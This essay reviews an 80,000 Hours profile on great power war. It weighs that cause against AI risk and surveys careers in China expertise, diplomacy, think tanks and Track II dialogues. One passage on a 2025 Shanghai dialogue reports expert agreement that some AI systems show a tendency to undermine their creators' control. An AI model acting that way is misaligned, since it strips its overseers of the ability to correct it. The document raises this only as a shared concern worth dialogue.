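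The indirect risk, which Clare leaves out of his range, could be much larger. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a fifth of that risk (an invented figure) exists only because rival governments hurry or refuse to cooperate. That rivalry would then add one percentage point of risk, which is 20 times the bottom of Clare's range and half the top.

The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the more reason they have to worry about tension between the great powers. But this is mostly a reason to work on the rivalry over AI. Easing tension on the border between China and India could prevent a war, but it would do little to stop American and Chinese companies from cutting corners on safety.

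### How crowded the two fields are

Clare estimates that about 13,000 people work on the issues in his profile. He assumes that 250,000 American government employees do work broadly related to great power war and that 5% of their effort goes to these issues, which gives 12,500. The same share of 10,000 researchers in universities and think tanks adds 500. Including other countries could double or triple the total. He compares this with about 400 people working on existential risk from AI.

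The estimate of 400 people is out of date. Benjamin Hilton published it in January 2023, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people...*, with a range of 200 to 1,000. He left out about 800 people in complementary roles. A 2025 analysis, which included only organisations that call their work "AI safety", counted 1,100 people. Todd relies on it for his figure of about 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, meaning research to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the damage if they don't. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimates that "a few thousand" people work on the most important risks from AI. Todd thinks a newcomer could still be among the first 10,000.

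If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the ratio between the two fields has dropped from about 32:1 to about 4:1. AI is still more neglected on these figures, but by much less.

These figures also count different things. The war figure covers some of the staff of a large bureaucracy, and Clare thinks only a small number of them focus on worst cases such as extinction. Hilton counted people who work directly on preventing an existential catastrophe. The number for war would be far below 13,000 by that standard, while Clare's looser standard would add to the AI count a share of the officials and engineers who work on AI regulation, security and reliability.

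The 5% is also a guess. If the right share were 1%, the war total would be 2,600, about the same as the newer figure for AI. Preventing war is clearly a crowded field, but preventing the very worst wars may not be.

### Whether anyone knows which policies help

Even an influential adviser may not know what to recommend. Clare writes that scholars of international relations disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomatic contact make countries more peaceful. The long-term effects of a policy are hard to predict, and bad advice can make war more likely. Export controls on AI chips, for example, could plausibly raise or lower the risk of war.

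Nuclear weapons show how hard the trade-offs are. Clare thinks they may have made a great power war about ten times deadlier but also about ten times less likely. If so, the expected number of deaths stays the same. Someone worried mainly about extinction might still prefer a world without the weapons, because a rare war that kills a billion people could threaten humanity's survival in a way that more frequent wars killing 100 million each would not.

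Advice is much less valuable when the adviser doesn't know whether a policy will help or harm. If the right policy would do as much good as the wrong one would do harm, an adviser who is right 60% of the time does, on average, a fifth as much good as one who is always right (60% minus 40%). One who is right 55% of the time does a tenth as much. Clare therefore recommends trying to improve decisions case by case rather than campaigning for particular policies.

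Work on AI risk has a similar problem. Todd admits that there are "radical disagreements over what needs to be done", and that progress is much harder to measure than in global health. But testing whether a model hides dangerous abilities is probably less likely to backfire than changing a policy on sanctions or alliances.

### The ten-times calculation

Easing tension between the great powers would reduce all five of Clare's risks. But he guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Five divided by ten is a half, so work on war would do about half as much good. He concludes that people should usually work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times more effective working on war. He calls this "a very rough calculation" and says he could easily be wrong.

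The answer depends heavily on the estimate that easing tension is ten times harder, which Clare doesn't derive. If it is five times harder, the two options are equal. If it is 20 times harder, work on war is worth a quarter as much. Doubt about which policies help could by itself account for the factor of ten, since an adviser who is right 55% of the time achieves a tenth as much as one who is always right.

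The calculation also assumes that the five risks are equal. The AI risk could instead be six units and each of the other four one unit, for a total of ten. Easing tension would then be worth a sixth as much as working on AI (10 ÷ 6 ÷ 10), but as much as working on any one of the others (10 ÷ 1 ÷ 10).

Clare's calculation includes only the AI risk that comes through war, but AI could also cause a catastrophe in peacetime, and someone who makes AI safer reduces that risk too. Including it means adding the direct risk from war to the part of AI risk that comes from great power rivalry, then dividing the sum by the whole AI risk and by the difficulty factor. The table shows the results, using the invented one-fifth share from earlier. A value of 1 means that work on war is worth as much as work on AI.

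| AI risk | Direct war risk | Easing tension 10 times harder | 5 times harder | Twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.10 |

Work on war is worth more than work on AI in only one of the 12 cases. With Clare's factor of ten, it is worth between a fiftieth and about a fifth as much, so someone two or three times better at work on war would still do more good working on AI. But he chose that factor with risks like biological catastrophe in mind, and AI risk may be harder to reduce. 80,000 Hours reports that most AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI.

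The table also treats easing tension as a single task. Someone who helps the United States and China agree on AI safety standards may reduce both the risk of war and the risk from AI, and agreeing on standards may be easier than improving the whole relationship. That is a good reason to combine the two fields, as 80,000 Hours recommends.

### Reasons to choose differently

Qureshi argues for putting AI first partly because the people with the most influence over it have other priorities. AI companies want to make money, and politicians think about the next election. But she calls it "certainly reasonable" to work on something else, and suggests that people who find the risks from AI too uncertain might work on preventing catastrophic wars instead. Todd would rather someone took an "amazing opportunity" on a lower-ranked problem than a "mediocre" one on a top problem.

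Some critics reject the high estimates of AI risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", expect future systems to be tools that people control, not agents with their own goals. Yann LeCun has called worries about extinction "preposterous". Either view would make war more important by comparison, since governments can still fight over tools and use them as weapons. If AI risk were 0.1% and the direct risk from war 1%, the two would be about equal even with the factor of ten in AI's favor.

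This possibility also counts against 80,000 Hours' decision to do little new research outside AI, because an organisation that is unsure of its ranking can learn from people who work on other problems. The best reply is that governments already employ thousands of people to think about war, so the problem will still get attention if 80,000 Hours sends its readers to work on something else.

Another option is to help societies survive a war. None of the five issues Clare recommends covers this, although his reasoning gives it some support. He guesses that humanity would eventually recover even from a collapse of civilisation. A disaster would have to kill about 99.999% of people to leave fewer than 100,000 alive, and the survivors would still have industrial knowledge and tools. Much of the danger may therefore come after the fighting, from famine in a nuclear winter, engineered diseases or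 another disaster before societies have rebuilt.

Food reserves and protective equipment would help whether or not diplomacy worked, and people could stockpile them without knowing which foreign policy was best. Some of this is already part of preparing for pandemics, which 80,000 Hours ranks above war. Todd recommends stockpiling protective equipment and using ultraviolet light to sterilise the air in buildings. But these preparations wouldn't help people killed in the first hours of a war, and a rival might mistake very large preparations for a plan to start one.

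## The careers it recommends: China expertise, diplomacy and security policy

For people whose personal fit favours work on war, 80,000 Hours recommends five issues, which Clare chose after talking to experts.

| Issue | An example of the work |
|---|---|
| The riskiest relationships between countries | Translating and explaining influential Chinese texts for English readers, as the Center for Strategic Translation does |
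| Crisis management | Research on hotlines, like the work by Thomas Schelling that helped bring about the Moscow–Washington line after the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Major foreign policies | Studying whether sanctions or export controls make conflict more likely, as an official, a think tank researcher or a journalist |
| International control of dangerous weapons | Assessing proposals for agreements on bioweapons or military AI |
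| National control of dangerous weapons | Finding out how a country's warning systems could fail, and whether AI would make false alarms more or less likely |

Work on false alarms can matter a great deal even if the alarms are rarely dangerous. Suppose the chance that one starts a nuclear war is 0.5% a year (an invented figure). The chance over a century would then be 39%, and halving the annual risk would cut that to 22%.

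Clare is less sure about domestic politics, such as helping to elect less warlike politicians.

He advises people to combine foreign policy with a second field, such as AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons. Thousands of people work on great power war, but very few know both of the fields that a narrower question involves. In 2022 Jordan Schneider, who runs the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that about five researchers outside government specialised in China's nuclear policy and another five in its semiconductor policy. He could think of three who worked on Chinese biotechnology, none of them with catastrophic risks in mind.

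Someone arranging talks on AI safety, for instance, needs to know whom to invite. Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that China's economic planning agency began coordinating AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared, while the science ministry now focuses on long-term strategy. An AI researcher is unlikely to know this, and a China specialist may not know which technical questions to ask at the talks.

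### Government, think tanks and universities

80,000 Hours sorts the relevant US government jobs into four groups:

- **Analysts** study other countries and advise on threats. Early in the Cold War, American analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was larger than their own and pulling ahead, which helped drive the arms race.
- **Decision-makers** turn research into policy. They include political appointees and career civil servants.
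- **Programme managers** decide how to spend budgets. One State Department programme spends about $90 million a year on stopping the spread of dangerous weapons, so a manager who made it 1% more effective would add the equivalent of $900,000 a year.
- **Diplomats** work with other governments to carry out policy.

People usually enter these careers through a policy master's or a law degree, ideally in Washington, followed by a policy fellowship. Many of these jobs are closed to non-citizens, but Clare thinks people in India or the larger NATO countries could do a lot of good in their own governments.

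Think tanks give researchers more time to study a problem and build a reputation, and many people move between them and government. Clare suggests large ones such as the Carnegie Endowment and CSIS, and specialist ones such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He is less keen on universities because he thinks carrying out policy is more of a bottleneck than research, although a master's or PhD may still be necessary to get a good job elsewhere.

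This is hard to reconcile with his view that scholars disagree about what prevents war. If nobody knows which policy is right, carrying one out well may not help. His claim is more convincing for measures that both sides already want. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither the United States nor China has institutions that combine the technical skill to test AI models with authority over national security. It warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agencies can carry it out.

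### What has changed since 2025

The State Department laid off more than 1,350 people in July 2025, according to 1A's *If You Can Keep It* (2026). Some of them did the work that Clare recommends. NPR (2025) reported that the department had fired civil servants with years of experience in the region around the South China Sea, and that it was unclear who would take over some of their work. The department said other offices would cover the necessary work. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) printed an account by an adviser on chemical and biological weapons who had managed non-proliferation programmes worth over $50 million.

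In May 2026 the department also removed more than 200 Foreign Service officers while hiring new staff, according to the federal employees' union AFGE. JBizNews' *State Department Finalizes Layoffs of More Than 200 Diplomats* adds that they included people with rare language skills. Some of the officers had probably received notice the summer before, so the two totals may overlap.

The ways into government work have also narrowed. In February 2025, President Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a long-standing route from graduate school into federal jobs. A former member of the State Department's recruitment office wrote in another 2025 issue of The Foreign Service Journal that the department had closed that office.

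The department is still recruiting new diplomats, but they have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from, and laid-off specialists are probably competing with new graduates for the same think tank jobs. Expertise is also less certain to reach the people who make decisions. The American news station KEYT reports that business associates and relatives of the president are leading the most sensitive negotiations, often without experienced diplomats.

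These changes give more reason for caution to someone applying now than to someone starting to learn Chinese. Eighteen months of language study followed by a two-year master's would take until the middle of 2030, well into the next administration.

### Becoming a China specialist

80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)* estimates that an English speaker needs around 18 months of full-time study to learn Chinese, compared with six months for a Western European language. It also recommends living in the country for at least a year. The 18-month estimate comes from American diplomats' training, which allows about 2,200 class hours for Chinese, or 28 hours a week.

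The same guide says that learning to write Chinese takes much longer and "isn't clearly worth it", but also that the most useful roles probably require enough fluency to write a newspaper article about biotechnology. Conversational Chinese may be enough to organise meetings, but an analyst who has to interpret Communist Party documents should plan on several years of study.

An older 80,000 Hours guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, lists prices for classes and living expenses in Beijing or Shanghai that total about $27,000 to $31,000 over 18 months. Students can reduce the cost by choosing a cheaper city, teaching English or winning a place on a programme such as the Schwarzman Scholarship at Tsinghua University.

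80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* describes the jobs this could lead to. Technical researchers could work on AI safety at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, or at universities that already do safety research, such as Peking University and Tsinghua. Working at a company could do harm by speeding up AI development, so the guide recommends it only under leaders who already care about the risks. Policy researchers could join a Western think tank. Chinese think tanks usually have closer ties to their government, so their staff can influence policy more directly, but it is hard for foreigners to get jobs there.

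Translation is another option. Western writing on AI quickly appears in Chinese, but far less Chinese writing appears in English. Language models can now do much of the plain translation, so the scarcer skill is probably knowing which documents matter and what their authors meant.

In the guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance. It got this figure in 2021 by multiplying two guesses, that fewer than 1,000 people worked in AI governance worldwide and that fewer than 10% of them worked on coordination. It has since updated other parts of the guide, such as its list of think tanks (as of 2026), but not this figure, and there seems to be no newer count.

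80,000 Hours rates the AI path only "sometimes recommended", based on a shallow investigation, and the broader China path "recommended", based on a medium-depth one. But the guide to the China path still says China's 2017 AI plan was announced "last summer", so much of the research is probably about eight years old.

Russia and India get much less attention. 80,000 Hours' *Specialist in emerging global powers* calls expertise in them "under-researched". The other guides rank Russia below China because its technology industry is weaker, and India partly because so many Indians already speak English. These are reasons to expect less influence over AI, but they have little to do with the risk of war. Clare's profile includes forecasts of about a one in five chance each for a US–Russia war and a China–India war. Someone mainly worried about war therefore has a better case for studying Russia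 or India than these guides suggest. Studying Russia does present serious practical obstacles, since the British and American governments advised against all travel there in January 2026.

### The chance of making a difference

80,000 Hours expects the median person on the China and AI path to have little impact, because four conditions must all hold for someone to have much impact. The person must be in a position to influence key decisions at the right time, and must have the judgement and knowledge to improve them. AI must turn out to have very large risks or benefits. Coordination must be possible, but not so easy that it would happen anyway.

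To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chances are 20%, 50%, 70% and 40%, in that order. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 2.8%. The path would then beat a job with a certain but modest benefit only if success were worth at least 36 times as much.

The last two conditions are the same for everyone in the field. On these numbers, there is a 28% chance that both hold, in which case about ten out of every 100 people would have a large impact. If either fails, nobody's work makes much difference. Adding more people increases the number of successes if both conditions hold, but doesn't reduce the 72% chance that at least one fails. The guide still recommends the path to people who would be especially good at it, because the possible impact is very large and China expertise is useful in other careers.

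### Security clearances, citizenship and mistakes

Spending time in China or having close contact with Chinese citizens can make it harder to get a US security clearance. 80,000 Hours has heard that even visiting China might rule someone out of some Western government jobs. However, the Boren Awards, which fund language study for future federal employees, list China among their preferred destinations. Schneider thinks attending a recognised academic programme in China is probably safer than freelancing there. He also suggests learning Chinese in Taiwan.

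Only US citizens can get a US security clearance, but probably only a small fraction of think tank jobs require one, according to the guide. Chinese citizenship matters most for work close to the Chinese government and is usually unimportant in coordination work, which benefits from a mix of nationalities. But Chinese citizens may face extra scrutiny if they want to be China analysts in Washington, and studying abroad for more than six months can disqualify them from some public-sector jobs in China.

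80,000 Hours also warns that working for a Western think tank with an anti-China reputation can make it much harder to work on coordination with China later. Someone who wants both a government job that requires a security clearance and the trust of Chinese colleagues may therefore have to choose between them early, before knowing which would be more useful.

Mistakes can also damage other people's work. 80,000 Hours advises against trying to build a broad effective altruism movement in China, since the government is wary of outside groups and a bad first impression is hard to undo. Translation can also cause problems, as one possible Chinese term for "existential risk" differs by one character from the Chinese name of the video game *Resident Evil*.

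### Whether unofficial talks change policy

In Track II diplomacy, non-officials from rival countries, such as academics and retired generals, meet to share information and build trust. 80,000 Hours recommends the job of organising these meetings to people who know two countries well, and notes that the meetings can continue when governments have stopped talking.

Clare writes that such meetings contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences. The argument for the treaty was that a country will build more missiles if its rival can shoot some of them down. American scientists made this case to Soviet colleagues at unofficial conferences in the 1960s. Soviet leaders saw defences as harmless at the time, but later changed their minds. Both governments had other reasons to sign, because missile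 defences were expensive and unreliable, and Clare does not say how much difference the meetings made.

More direct evidence comes from recent years. China cut off military talks with the US in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top White House official on China, says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the US used Track II meetings to float ideas about who should attend renewed talks and what they should discuss. The US then took those ideas into formal negotiations, and in 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, says the leaders' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was "only possible" because of years of quiet dialogue.

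Beran's account is more useful than Shanahan's because she describes how ideas moved from the unofficial meetings into the official ones. Shanahan's claim is harder to check. Both have reasons to think well of Track II, since Shanahan has taken part in it and Beran is about to lead an organisation that runs several dialogues. Even without the meetings, two governments that wanted to resume talks might have found another way to test ideas. Dialogues that led nowhere also rarely make the news.

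At a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, leading Chinese AI scientists and governance experts were among those who agreed that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. This is good evidence that experts in both countries share a worry, but not that either government has acted on it. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) draws on seven years of another AI dialogue to argue for continuing such talks despite the rivalry. Official AI talks have also resumed since the May 2026 summit (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), with a round in September (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). It is too early to tell how much the unofficial talks influenced the official ones.

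Track II dialogues are at least cheap. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* describes a $300,000 grant for a Carnegie Endowment project that includes dialogues on AI, and another of $429,000 for a forum to coordinate the many separate dialogues, which often duplicate one another. The charity also paid to restart what it calls the only US–China Track II dialogue on strategic nuclear issues, whose members had not met in person for five years. Even a small chance of helping the two governments agree could justify these costs. But Scott Kennedy of CSIS told NPR that the talks need some government support on both sides, and that they can gain time but can't replace political leadership.

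### Too few experts, or too few jobs

Schneider argues that the West studies China far too little. In 2022 he and Pradyumna Prasad estimated that only about 700 people outside government did research on China that might reach policymakers in Washington. By comparison, the Federal Reserve alone employs more than 400 PhD economists. Schneider thinks better knowledge could prevent disastrous mistakes. He suggests that if American officials had understood Japan's internal politics before 1941, they might have designed sanctions that did not lead to Pearl Harbor. Research can also calm fears. For example, CSET helped correct a claim in Pentagon speeches that overstated China's spending on AI about a hundredfold.

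Some of Clare's readers doubted that more research would do much to prevent war. A longtime China analyst at the CIA told him that lack of understanding was not a major cause of the risk, because material interests and ideology drive most decisions. The analyst still supported the idea because it would cost so little. Clare thought it plausible that the median think tank report has roughly no effect on policy.

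Schneider's figures also complicate the advice to become a China specialist. He estimated that think tanks and similar organisations had only about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26, and warned students that there were more qualified applicants than jobs. If so, an extra Mandarin speaker will often take a post that someone almost as good would have filled. Paying for more posts might help more. Schneider thought $10 million over two years could double the number of young analysts entering the field. For an individual, a rare combination such as Chinese and machine learning is more likely to make a difference than Chinese alone.

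### The job board and the Quincy Institute

When Clare published his summary of the profile in 2023, a commenter worried that weapons companies fund some of the think tanks that shape foreign policy. The commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to promote the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for military restraint. Clare found Quincy interesting but controversial, and sometimes dogmatic. He couldn't tell whether its work did more good than harm, so he would not recommend adding it to the job board at that time.

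The commenter accepted much of this but saw a risk of systematic bias because the board listed CSIS and RAND, which the commenter considered more interventionist or dependent on arms makers' money. The worry about funding has some basis. Schneider found that Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman were the only companies that consistently gave major think tanks more than $500,000 a year, and the profile lists defence companies among those that can gain from international tension.

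Clare's doubt about Quincy applies equally to think tanks that favour a stronger military, since more weapons might deter a war or provoke one. If uncertainty about the effects is enough to keep Quincy off the job board, it should count against the others too. Listing both kinds of think tank would better fit his advice to improve decisions case by case.
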